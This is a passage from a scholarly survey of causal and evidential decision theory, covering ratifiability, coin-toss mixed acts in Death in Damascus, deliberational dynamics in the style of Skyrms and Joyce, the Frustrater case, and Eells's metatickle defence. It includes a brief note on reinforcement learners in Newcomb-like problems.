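Home is now the only ratifiable option, so an agent who insists on ratifiability must stay there and expect 2, though she would expect 4 if she went to Aleppo. The new option has removed EDT's fallback role and left her worse off by her own estimate.

Schwarz credits Skyrms with this kind of objection and illustrates it with a case in which an agent may open one of two opaque boxes, or open neither and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw that she would open the black box, it holds $2 and the white box holds $1 million. If he foresaw that she would open the white box, it holds $1 and the black box holds $1,000. If he foresaw that she would open neither, both are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, although she can be practically sure of getting at least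 a dollar if she opens a box.

A ratificationist could answer that this only repeats the taunt about the money. People who stay at home were never in a position to get 4, because for them both cities were deadly. That is a fair reply to the bare comparison of 4 with 2. But two-boxers can also appeal to dominance, which doesn't support staying home, because if Death is waiting in one city, the other is worth 10. CDT itself recommends home only to someone who is already at least 60% sure that she will stay there. The test requires everyone to stay home, including people who have no reason to think that Death expects them to.

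Egan's own objection to lexical ratificationism, the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, has the same structure. *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) retells it and credits the idea to Anil Gupta. Most cigar smokers have a medical condition that makes cigarettes better for them than cigars and makes not smoking very harmful. Most cigarette smokers have a condition that makes cigars better for them than cigarettes and also makes not smoking harmful. Non-smokers do best by not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option. Yet someone who leans towards cigars seems to have, at most, a reason to switch to cigarettes, and no reason to give up both.

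*Problems for Decision Theories* defends the ratificationist here. The evidence about the agent's condition must come from her final decision, because if a mere leaning towards cigars were the evidence, she could notice it and smoke cigarettes. So if she follows a theory and decides not to smoke, she learns that she probably has neither condition, and not smoking is best for her. Egan replied that a decision theory should also guide our criticism of other people's choices, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker she should not have smoked, when not smoking would probably have harmed her.

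The defense shows that not smoking makes sense to someone who has decided not to smoke. But staying home also makes sense to someone who has decided to stay home, and that gives an undecided person no reason to stay home.

One repair is to apply the test to groups of options. A group is closed if, supposing the agent chooses any option in it, the best option is also in it. The whole menu is always closed, so the useful groups are the closed ones that contain no smaller closed group. In Newcomb's problem the only such group is two-boxing by itself. With the home option there are two, home by itself and the two cities together. If the agent takes the option with the highest EV(A | A) across these groups, she goes to Aleppo. This rule no longer requires her to be content with her choice once she has made it, but it still rules out dominated options, because every option in such a group is best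 supposing she chooses some member of the group.

Egan held that no form of ratificationism would avoid his counterexamples. Johan Gustafsson disputed this in 2011 with a revised version of ratificationism, which he argues gives the intuitively right answer in the smoking, psychopath button and three-option cases.

### Leaving the choice to a coin

Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus because the agent learns where Death is from her choice of city. She could avoid learning this by performing a *mixed act*, in which a chance device with set probabilities makes the choice. Harper developed this proposal in a 1986 paper on mixed strategies and ratifiability.

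In the original version, Death is never wrong about which city she chooses. Here, survival is worth 10. She can also choose her city by tossing a fair coin. Death can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land, and if she does toss it, he is equally likely to be in either city.

| Value of | given that she goes to Aleppo | given that she goes to Damascus | given that she tosses |
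|---|---|---|---|
| Going to Aleppo | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Going to Damascus | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Tossing the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The toss is ratifiable, and neither city is. EDT also favors the toss, with 5 against 0 for each city.

The same pattern appears in game theory as a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. If Death is a player who wants to meet the agent, there is no equilibrium in which she picks one city for certain, because he would go there too and she would then prefer the other. In the only equilibrium, both choose each city with a probability of one half. If she used a coin that favored Aleppo 60 to 40, Death would do best to wait in Aleppo, and she would survive only 40% of the time.

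Skyrms generalizes the connection by treating the other players' acts as the states. An option is then ratifiable if it is a best reply to what the player would expect the others to do if she learned that she was choosing it. If all the players know what everyone will do, and each act is ratifiable, they are at a Nash equilibrium. In 1987, the game theorist Robert Aumann used the same notion, without identifying it as a separate concept, to argue that common knowledge of rationality leads to a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a player who privately learns which act she will perform has no incentive to choose a different one.

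The equilibrium is weak because all the entries in the last column are 5. Once she has decided to toss, she has no reason to change her mind, but no reason to keep to the toss either. Harper defended weak equilibria in a later paper. Still, if tossing makes her even slightly worse off, the toss is unratifiable.

### Tossing a coin and being undecided

Deciding to let a fair coin choose between two cities is different from being undecided and giving each city a probability of one half. Writers on these cases don't always distinguish the two. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) attributes to Joyce and Frank Arntzenius the view that the traveler should perform a mixed act, fleeing with a probability of 0.474 on one set of figures. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, report instead that such probabilities describe what the agent believes she will do at the end of deliberation.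 On their account, Joyce then lets her go to either city, and Arntzenius holds that CDT only tells her what to believe.

If deliberation leaves her undecided, something else must settle where she goes, and to her this tie-break looks like chance. Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, quotes Harper's remark that she "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Whether that protects her depends on whether Death can foresee the tie-break, just as the value of a coin depends on what he can foresee about it.

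A coin is useless against a predictor who foresees how it will fall. Levinstein and Soares call such a coin pseudo-random, meaning that Death can see a pattern in it but the agent can't. If she tosses it, Death will be waiting in whichever city it sends her to, so the toss is worth 0. But she doesn't know which city that is, so she gives each a probability of one half and values going straight to either at 5. The toss isn't ratifiable, and neither is any other option. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a causal agent who faces Death acts as if she had at least an even chance of survival, although she never believes that she can escape.

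Harper's proposal works against a predictor who foresees only the coin's odds, because he can exploit a biased coin but not a fair one. It fails against a predictor who punishes randomizing. If he fines the agent 1 for tossing, then given that she tosses, each city is still worth 5 but the toss is worth only 4, so again nothing is ratifiable. For such reasons, Skyrms warned against simply assuming that a ratifiable option exists.

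Schwarz considers a way to make a ratifiable option available more often. If an agent's real options are decisions rather than bodily acts, as Bales and others hold, then perhaps remaining undecided to some degree is also an option. In the two-box case, the agent could remain undecided between black and white while leaning strongly towards white. On the figures above, the boxes have equal value when the probability that the predictor foresaw white is about 99.9%, and each is then worth about $999. This undecided state is ratifiable, and so is taking one cent to open neither box. A rule that selects the ratifiable option with the highest EV(A | A) now gives a sensible answer. But the $999 depends on the predictor not knowing which box she will end up opening, and Schwarz asks what she should do if the predictor severely punishes indecision.

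### Dicing with Death

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed adds a fee for the coin and uses the case to argue against CDT. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Aleppo or Damascus, and he is almost never wrong about a choice between the two. A merchant offers her a fair coin for a small fee, f. Heads will send her to Aleppo and tails to Damascus. Death can foresee whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land, because it is indeterministic. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's payoffs.

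| | Heads, and Death waits in Aleppo | Tails, and Death waits in Aleppo | Heads, and Death waits in Damascus | Tails, and Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | −f | 10 − f | 10 − f | −f |

She survives half the time if she tosses, but almost certainly dies if she picks a city herself. If Death is right 99% of the time, EDT values each city at 0.1 and the toss at 5 − f, so it recommends paying any fee f below 4.9.

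CDT uses her plain probability that Death is in Aleppo, x:

U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − x)

U(Damascus) = 10x

U(toss) = 5 − f

When she is evenly undecided, x is one half, both cities are worth 5, and the coin isn't worth any fee. Whatever x is, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, and CDT never ranks the paid toss first. Levinstein and Soares give an example in which she values her life at $1,000 and the coin costs $1. For a causal agent, the toss is then worth $499 and at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more. They find it hard to believe that even firm defenders of CDT would turn the coin down.

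Causal theorists answered the psychopath button case by having Paul reflect on what he will do, but here no amount of reflection can make CDT favor the coin. Ratifiability doesn't favor it either because, supposing that she tosses, the fee f makes tossing slightly worse than going straight to a city. However, the toss fails the ratifiability test only by f, while each city fails it by nearly 10, and some later theories take this difference into account.

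Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that a causal agent wouldn't simply pick a city, because her deliberation would leave her evenly undecided. How well this indecision serves her depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz compares the average results, assuming Death is never wrong about what he can foresee.

| What Death can foresee | Follower of EDT | Undecided follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
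| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 − f | 5 |
| The coin only | 0 | 5 |
| The tie-break only | 5 − f | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, CDT does better in two of the four cases. The comparison is a little unfair to EDT, since it assumes that an agent who follows EDT can't choose to remain undecided. If she could, she would value that option at 5 in the first two cases and do as well as an agent who follows CDT.

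Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in Ahmed's case, where Death can foresee only the tie-break. An agent who is evenly undecided, and knows that Death has foreseen how she will break the tie, expects to die, so any outright choice looks better to her. But no outright choice survives reflection either, so CDT approves of none of her options, which Schwarz admits is awkward. He adds that the coin is somewhat less appealing if the fee for tossing it is, for example, both her arms. If she is fairly sure that she will toss, she thinks that choosing either city without the toss would give her an even chance of survival and let her keep her arms.

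He also suggests that a causal theorist might rank the states that fail by what each would be worth to someone in it. The decision to toss ranks highest by that measure. For outright choices, however, the measure is EV(A | A), the quantity that EDT maximizes, so the causal theorist would be using EDT's ranking to arrive at the coin toss.

Lu argues that the story needs to explain how Death can foresee every choice but not a coin toss. After considering several explanations, Lu finds it unclear that tossing is still the intuitive choice. On this view, a causal theorist can accept the verdict and refuse the coin. But Levinstein and Soares offer an explanation that seems coherent, which is that Death could run a copy of the agent's decision procedure. This would show him whether she will buy the coin, but not how an indeterministic coin will land. Under their own functional decision theory,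 the agent asks what would follow if that procedure gave a different result, and she buys the coin. Lu's causal theorist is right that paying the fee doesn't change where Death is waiting, but an agent who saves the fee by going straight to a city should still expect to find him there.

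## Deliberation as a process in causal decision theory

Before she settles on a city, an agent who leans towards Aleppo already has some evidence that Death is there. CDT uses her present beliefs, so she should take this evidence into account, recalculate what each city is worth, and see whether she still leans the same way. Skyrms modeled this process in the 1980s and developed the model further in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Several defenders of CDT have since used it to answer cases like Egan's.

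### The feedback loop

The agent begins with act probabilities, which affect how likely she thinks each state is. She then calculates the expected value of each option. The average of these values, weighted by her act probabilities, is what she expects from the decision as a whole, which Skyrms called the *status quo*. If an option looks better than the status quo, she becomes more inclined to choose it, and so more confident that she will. That changes her beliefs about the states and therefore the expected values, so she recalculates. She has reached a deliberational equilibrium when another round would change nothing.

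A precise model needs a rule for how far her probabilities move in each round. Skyrms looked at rules that *seek the good*: they raise the probability of an option only if it looks better than the status quo, and they raise the total probability of all the options that do. One of them is the Nash map, which takes its name from the game theorist John Nash:

new p(A) = (k · p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov)

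Here cov(A), the "covetability" of A, is the amount by which A's expected value exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The sum runs over all the options. The number k measures the agent's caution. The larger k is, the less she moves in each round.

Take the uneven Death in Damascus, with a as the probability that she goes to Aleppo. At a = 0.5, Aleppo is worth 6.5 and Damascus 3.5, so the status quo is 5. Aleppo exceeds it by 1.5 and Damascus falls short, so the covetabilities are 1.5 and 0. If k = 10,

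new a = (10 × 0.5 + 1.5) / (10 + 1.5) = 6.5 / 11.5 ≈ 0.565

Aleppo is now worth about 6.17 and Damascus about 3.83. Aleppo still looks better, but by less, and the next round raises her probability of going there to about 0.605. That probability continues towards 0.8 in smaller and smaller steps. At 0.8 she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so each city is worth 5 and she has no reason to change the probability further.

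Less cautious agents can overshoot the equilibrium. Someone who starts at 0.9 with k = 10 moves to 0.826. With k = 1, she drops to 0.474 and jumps back to 0.806 before she begins to settle. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that step-by-step rules can produce such swings in Death in Damascus, while rules that adjust continuously approach the equilibrium without them.

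### Murder Lesion

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, applies the model to Murder Lesion, Egan's case of a would-be killer who may have a brain lesion. Joyce keeps the payoffs (10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for refraining) and adds that the killer misses if she has the lesion and hits if she doesn't. In her population, 30% of people have the lesion. 70% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

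She therefore starts out 28% likely to shoot. Of the people who shoot, 75% have the lesion, compared with 12.5% of those who refrain. Since she thinks she is 30% likely to have it, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4 to her. Egan concludes that CDT recommends shooting.

Joyce denies it. On his view, CDT specifies how she should *evaluate* her options at each moment. She should act on the evaluation only if she has taken in all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, and the evaluation is compatible with her being confident that she will do whatever has the highest expected value. At the start, neither condition holds. Shooting looks best to her only because she is 72% sure she won't do it. Once she notices that she prefers shooting, she has evidence that she is more likely to shoot, and so more likely to have the lesion.

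The conditional values show where this leads. Given that she shoots, shooting is worth −5, and given that she refrains, it is worth 7.5. If p is her probability of shooting,

U(shoot) = −5p + 7.5(1 − p) = 7.5 − 12.5p

This is 4 when p is 0.28 and reaches zero when p is 0.6. At that point she thinks she is 50% likely to have the lesion, and shooting and refraining are worth the same. So the equilibrium is a 60% probability of shooting.

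But this calculation assumes that shooters remain 75% likely to have the lesion, however likely she becomes to shoot. Joyce calls this "free" updating. Oddly, it requires her to believe at equilibrium, where she is 60% likely to shoot, that someone like her would shoot 90% of the time with the lesion and 30% of the time without it, although the population figures are 70% and 10%. In "constrained" updating, she instead keeps the 70% and 10% fixed and adjusts her other beliefs to fit. Shooting and refraining still have equal value when she is 50% likely to have the lesion, but her probability of shooting is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. The conditional values also change during deliberation. By the end, shooting is worth −7.5 given that she shoots and 5 given that she refrains.

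Joyce thinks constrained updating fits the case better, because the agent has no reason to think she is special. He ties the choice between free and constrained updating to views about free will. An agent who updates freely treats her act as unrestricted by the lesion, while one who updates under constraint treats it as partly an effect of the lesion. He admits that he has no principled argument against free updating.

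Joyce concedes to Egan that shooting and refraining differ importantly, since a rational agent will end up leaning towards refraining by 60 to 40. But with free updating, she leans towards shooting by the same margin. The concession therefore depends on the case for constrained updating, which Joyce presents as an inclination.

### What she may do at equilibrium

At equilibrium, every option the agent might still choose has the same expected value, so CDT gives no further guidance. Joyce concludes that she may choose any of them. He calls this "picking", since choosing one does not mean she judges it to be better. His slogan is "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!" CDT requires the agent to reason her way to a 40% probability of shooting, and after that she can rationally shoot or refrain.

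In his 2008 paper *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius goes further and argues that an ideally rational person never has the wrong beliefs, so she must be in equilibrium all along. He thinks the story about deliberation only helps us see that an equilibrium exists. Armendt reports that Arntzenius also identifies mixed acts with states of belief. On this view, someone who acts while 80% sure that she will go to Aleppo performs the mixed act of going there with a probability of 80%. This would explain why some writers attribute a mixed act to him, while others attribute only a requirement on beliefs.

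Armendt himself thinks no special requirement is needed. CDT recommends whatever has the highest expected value given the agent's current beliefs, whether or not she has reached an equilibrium. If she stops deliberating because she is tired or interrupted, the rational act is the one that looks best when she stops. If she reaches equilibrium, she may choose any act that is tied for best. Armendt points out that deliberation takes time and effort, and that the equilibrium is hard to find in complicated cases, so he recommends that she "just pick" once she recognizes that she is in this kind of decision.

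He says the three accounts differ little in practice, which is true of the original Death in Damascus, but they can differ more in the uneven version. For Armendt, an agent who has to stop at a = 0.5 should go to Aleppo, and one who has to stop at a = 0.9 should go to Damascus. For Joyce, an agent who has finished deliberating may go to either city. On Arntzenius's view, she goes to Aleppo with probability 0.8.

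All three accounts have trouble with the psychopath button. On the payoffs used earlier, Paul's equilibrium is a 4.3% probability of pressing. Joyce can say that Paul will lean heavily towards refraining, but he must also say that pressing is permissible. Arntzenius's mixed act includes a small probability of pressing. If Paul has to stop deliberating while he is only 1% likely to press, Armendt's account recommends pressing. And "just pick" ignores the 96-to-4 lean, which is the only thing at equilibrium that favors refraining. People who find pressing absurd think that Paul shouldn't press at all, not merely that he should be unlikely to.

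Armendt explains the intuition against shooting differently. He suggests that Egan's readers take one step of the deliberation, see that a person who prefers to shoot probably has the lesion, and stop. If they went on, they would see that refraining undermines itself too. This is a plausible account of people's first reaction. But it implies that the intuition should weaken or reverse once they take the next step, and in the button case it doesn't seem to. Someone can still think Paul was right to refrain while understanding that, having refrained, he will think that pressing would probably have been safe.

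Joyce and Arntzenius also disagree about regret. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act. Joyce accepts that whoever shoots or refrains will come to think the other option was better, but he sees nothing wrong with this when no option is ratifiable. Armendt agrees with Joyce.

### Where deliberation starts and how it moves

In a self-frustrating choice between two options, the agent ends up at the same equilibrium wherever she starts, but in a self-reinforcing choice her starting point can determine where she ends up. In the case of the fairy godmother's cake, Aleppo is worth 1 + 5a and Damascus 9 − 5a, where a is the agent's probability of going to Aleppo. The values are equal at a = 0.8, but an agent who starts near this equilibrium moves away from it. If she begins at 0.85, she finds Aleppo slightly better, becomes surer of going there, and finds it better still. An agent who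 begins at 0.75 moves towards Damascus. The first ends up expecting 6 and the second 9, although they faced the same decision and reasoned in the same way.

So the dependence on what the agent expects to do, which Hare and Hedden object to, remains in these cases. Requiring her to deliberate to the end removes it only when there is a single equilibrium. The model also treats an arbitrary starting point the same as one that is evidence of where the cake is.

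The rule for changing the probabilities might also matter. Joyce describes another rule that seeks the good, Bayesian dynamics, which multiplies an option's probability by the ratio of the option's value to the value of the status quo. From a = 0.5 in Death in Damascus, this gives 0.5 × 6.5/5 = 0.65, a longer first step than the Nash map's with k = 10. Both rules have an equilibrium at 0.8. But the Bayesian rule never raises a probability of zero, so an agent who begins certain of going to Damascus stays certain, while the Nash map lowers her probability of going there.

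Greg Lauro and Simon Huttegger apply the mathematical notion of *structural stability* to such questions. A process is structurally stable if small changes to it leave its overall pattern the same, including how many equilibria it has and which of them attract or repel nearby starting points. Deliberation in Death in Damascus is structurally stable. If Death becomes slightly more reliable, the equilibrium moves a little way from 0.8, but it still attracts deliberation from both sides. Deliberation is not structurally stable in a version of Newcomb's problem with nothing in the clear box. There, one-boxing and two-boxing are worth the same whatever the agent expects to do, so every act probability is an equilibrium. But with a single cent in the clear box, the Nash map takes her all the way to two-boxing.

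Structural stability gives some reassurance that a result doesn't depend on the exact numbers or rule, but the starting point can still matter. The cake case is structurally stable, since small changes leave it with two equilibria that attract and one between them that repels, yet the city the agent ends up in depends on where she began. A further difficulty, for which Armendt cites Lauro and Huttegger, is that a given rule may have no stable equilibrium when there are more than two options.

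Machines that learn from reward go through a similar process by trial and error. Many of them estimate each action's reward and increasingly take the actions with the highest estimates. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied such learners in environments that respond to the learner's policy, the probabilities with which it takes each action. They proved that if a learner's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box brings 10 and always taking both brings 5, but only two-boxing is ratifiable, so such a learner can't settle on the better policy. In Death in Damascus, it can only settle on choosing each city half the time, and a common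 type of learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate never settles at all. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each a third of the time, and proved that a broad class of learners almost surely never settles on any policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), built an agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case expected reward. With $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the other, it takes one box if the predictor is more than 55% accurate. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and the result doesn't extend the 2021 theorem to a new kind of learner.

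### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published a case in 2019 in which deliberation seems to lead a causal agent away from the sensible option. She can take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope contains $40 and the boxes contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has tried to keep the $100 from her. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put all $100 in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

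| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope. Solomon supposes that the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and divides his errors evenly between the other two predictions. If the agent takes a box, she then gets $7.50 on average, from a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $50.

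CDT never ranks the envelope first. The boxes contain $100 in total whatever the Frustrater predicted, so their expected values add up to $100, and at least one must be worth $50 or more, which is more than the envelope's $40. As the agent deliberates, leaning towards one box makes the other look better, and leaning towards the envelope makes both boxes worth about $50. The probability that she takes the envelope therefore falls to zero, and she ends up undecided between the boxes, giving each equal probability.

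Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the Frustrater can predict how she breaks the tie. If he can't, she can expect $50, and she is right to leave the envelope. If he predicts that choice as well as any other, she can expect only $7.50, even though each box seems to be worth $50 at the equilibrium she reaches. The second reading is the natural one, because the Frustrater is supposed to be a reliable predictor of what she takes.

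Solomon replies that the appeal of the envelope comes from risk aversion. He again uses Buchak's theory, with an agent who squares the chance of doing better. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. A box then gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100, so it is worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

to her. The envelope is still worth 40, so she prefers it.

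Risk aversion also changes where her deliberation ends. The less she expects to take the envelope, the riskier the boxes look, which makes the envelope more attractive again. On Solomon's figures, she reaches equilibrium with a probability of about 85% for the envelope and 7% for each box. She doesn't need to be very risk-averse to keep giving the envelope some probability. If she is sure the Frustrater predicted a box but has no idea which, she will prefer the envelope as long as she gives a 50% chance less than 40% of the weight of a certainty.

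In the psychopath button case, the same kind of caution can even remove the instability. Solomon's figures make Paul 5% likely to be a psychopath even if he refrains. With those figures, someone neutral about risk ends up about 5% likely to press the button, while someone who squares the probability of the better outcome ends up certain to refrain.

Causal theorists who think risk aversion is rational can therefore accept the intuition that favors the envelope, and those who think it is irrational can dismiss that intuition. But the first group gets less than Spencer and Wells wanted. At equilibrium, the cautious agent is indifferent between all three options, so she may still take a box. Outside equilibrium, she prefers a box if she is sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope. Solomon argues that any defense of the envelope for every attitude to risk must appeal to the fact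 that people who take boxes tend to get less than $40, and that causal theorists have already rejected such reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

They have, but they can't also appeal to dominance here, just as they can't with the psychopath button. Even a gambler who doesn't mind risk could find the envelope attractive, since he could prefer $40 to an average of $7.50.

Joyce has claimed that the Frustrater is equivalent to Ahmed's case of Dicing with Death, in which the agent can pay to have a coin choose her city. Solomon disagrees, because only the envelope removes the risk. Risk aversion therefore gives no reason to toss the coin, which he takes as a sign that his explanation doesn't cover too much. But a causal theorist then needs some other reply to people who would pay for the coin. Solomon also applies his explanation to Spencer's two-stage version of the Frustrater.

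### When the predictor punishes indecision

Skyrms could prove that there is always an equilibrium because he valued a state of indecision as the weighted average of its options. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, points out that indecision may be worse than this average. Suppose Death is right 60% of the time about someone who decides outright on a city, but always foresees where an undecided person will end up. Deciding on a city gives the agent a 40% chance of survival, and remaining undecided gives her none. While she is evenly undecided, going straight to either city seems to offer a 50% chance, and once she decides on one city, the other seems to have offered 60%. She therefore has no option that she would still endorse on reflection, just as when Death foresees the tie-break in Dicing with Death.

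One response is to treat the equilibrium as a set of beliefs about what the agent will do, and to deny that indecision is a state that causes her to act. Schwarz has two objections. First, he wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behavior, and a theory that only specifies beliefs does not do this when no option is ratifiable. Second, the problem can arise for beliefs too. Death's sister might be ready to kill the agent at once if the agent ends her deliberation unsure of what she will do. The agent would then do better to decide on a city than to reason herself into uncertainty.

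Gallow objected, in a comment on Schwarz's post, that the deliberational theory contradicts itself if indecision is an option. Suppose the options are Aleppo, Damascus and indecision, where indecision means certain death. In one equilibrium, the agent gives each city a probability of one half and indecision a probability of zero. But an agent in that equilibrium is undecided between the cities, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't another option alongside the cities. He still thinks it can be the solution to a decision problem, provided that its value includes whatever is bad about being undecided. On that view, the theory doesn't recommend indecision here and there is no contradiction, but there is also no equilibrium.

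Schwarz considers several responses to such cases. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or decision theory has no answer, or it is indeterminate what is permissible, or a backup rule should decide which unstable choices are acceptable. He is tempted to say that the agent should decide on either city, because a 40% chance of survival is better than none and the same complaint applies to both cities. That seems like the right advice, but it makes the equilibrium requirement harder to defend in other cases. If she may choose an unratifiable option here to avoid something much worse, it isn't clear why she should never do so when a poor ratifiable option is available.

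Armendt's account can handle Death's sister more easily. His agent doesn't have to reach an equilibrium, so she can stop while one city still looks better and go there. But which city looks better depends on when she stops.

### Whether she can predict her own choice

All of this assumes that a deliberating agent assigns probabilities to her own acts. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny this, and Levi summed up their view by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. Their main argument concerns bets on one's own acts. If someone offers the agent a ticket that costs $1 and pays $10 if she raises her hand within the next minute, she will buy it and raise her hand, whatever she expected to do beforehand. Her willingness to bet is therefore no evidence of how likely she thought the act was. They also argue that such probabilities would be useless in making a choice.

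Levi also worried about freedom. If the agent knows which option is best and is certain that she will choose rationally, she must be certain that she will choose that option. The other options then no longer seem open to her, and she has nothing left to deliberate about.

Rabinowicz examined the arguments about betting and usefulness in a 2002 paper and found that they don't rule out self-prediction. Alan Hájek rejected Levi's view outright in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that it is rational to assign probabilities to one's options while deliberating. The betting argument seems to prove too little, because bets are a bad way to measure other beliefs as well. For example, a bet on whether I will stay calm may make me nervous, but I can still have a view about how calm I will be.

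Joyce answers the worry about freedom by arguing that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. She becomes certain that she will go to Aleppo *by* deciding to go there, so her certainty doesn't limit her freedom. The charge of uselessness also fails if the model is right, because in Death in Damascus her act probabilities affect how likely she thinks Death is to be in each city.

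Joyce later reinterpreted act probabilities at equilibrium as measures of how strongly the agent is motivated to perform each act, though during deliberation they are still predictions. He borrows the idea from Aumann, who read the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. Murder Lesion has no other player, so the agent has to take an outsider's view of herself. She believes that people with her motives shoot 40% of the time, without necessarily believing that she herself is 40% likely to shoot.

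This makes the probabilities easier to accept. But the statistics connect the lesion with shooting, so the agent should base her estimate of whether she has the lesion on how likely she is to shoot. If her 40% no longer measures that, Joyce needs another reason for her to think she is 50% likely to have the lesion. He could say that her motives are themselves a symptom, though his description of the case gives no figures for motives.

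If Levi and Spohn are right, CDT can still evaluate the options, because the agent can have an opinion about where Death is without having one about where she will go. But she would have no act probabilities to put into the Nash map, so a causal theorist could no longer answer Egan by describing where the agent's deliberation would end.

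## Deliberation as a process in evidential decision theory

An agent who follows EDT, like one who follows CDT, can change her beliefs about the state by reflecting on her own leanings. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that this removes the conflict between the two theories over Newcomb's problem. They thought that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice, so she should take both boxes under either theory.

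### Tickles and metatickles

Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, the million is equally likely whichever act she performs, so the tickle *screens off* the state from the act. EDT then favors two-boxing, because it yields an extra $1,000.

Nobody has such a tickle, but Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that a rational agent always has a substitute. He assumed that the predictor can forecast her choice because some common cause lies behind both the forecast and the choice. This cause can affect what a rational person does only by giving her certain beliefs and desires, which lead her to judge one act best. If she knows what she believes and wants, she already has all the evidence about the common cause that her act could give her. This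 self-knowledge is the *metatickle*. If T stands for the metatickle and M for the million being in the box,

P(M | she takes one box, and T) = P(M | she takes both, and T) = P(M | T)

The idea is easiest to see in medical cases like that of Egan's Susan. If the condition that causes lung cancer makes people smoke by making them want to, she has evidence that she has the condition as soon as she notices how much she wants a cigarette. Refraining wouldn't then make the condition any less likely, so she may as well smoke.

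Jeffrey argued for the same conclusion in 1981 without mentioning common causes. He pointed out that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not on those she started with. By then she practically knows what she will do, so doing it adds almost nothing to her evidence.

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how deliberation changes the evidence an agent's act gives her. In Newcomb's problem, her act is strong evidence about the million when she starts deliberating, but is supposed to be no evidence by the time she finishes. Skyrms tried to model what happens in between and found that she may never reach that final state.

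### Skyrms's obstacle

Let p again be the agent's probability of two-boxing. Let x be the probability of the million given that she takes one box, and y its probability given that she takes both. By Lewis's calculation, EDT favors two-boxing only if the gap x − y is smaller than 0.001. If the predictor is 80% reliable, the gap starts at 0.6.

Skyrms assumed that p moves towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. If x and y stay at 0.8 and 0.2, the agent becomes increasingly sure that she will take one box. To represent Eells's view fairly, Skyrms let the gap between x and y depend on p. The gap is widest when she is undecided and shrinks continuously to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because an agent who is nearly certain of her act has little left to learn from it.

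Any curve of this shape can illustrate the process, such as a gap of 2.4p(1 − p), which is 0.6 when p is one half. One-boxing is then worth $599,000 more than two-boxing, so p falls, and the gap falls with it. When p reaches about 0.04%, the gap is 0.001, the two acts have the same value, and deliberation stops. If p fell further, two-boxing would look better and p would rise again, so this equilibrium is stable.

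The two acts are also worth the same at a second point, at about 99.96%. An agent who starts above it becomes certain that she will take both boxes. An agent who starts below it ends up almost sure that she will take one. In Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", but they don't lead her to take both boxes. Since the two acts have equal value at the equilibrium she reaches, EDT arguably permits either. CDT forbids one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

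Eells replied in 1984 with a model that drops the assumption that p always moves towards the act that currently looks better. It adds an urgency to decide, which drives the agent out of indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that this is no longer EDT, because urgency is not part of the agent's beliefs or of how she values the outcomes. He also finds it unclear why urgency alone should push her towards taking two boxes rather than one.

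### Letting the correlation fade on its own

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for p but no longer makes the gap between x and y depend on p. As deliberation goes on, the larger of x and y falls and the smaller rises. Once they are equal, they stay equal, because an agent who has learned enough about her own inclinations has no reason to start treating her act as evidence again. He calls the set of states in which x and y are equal the Eells-Jeffrey manifold.

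In the simplest case, x and y always add up to 1, as they do for a predictor who is equally reliable about both choices.

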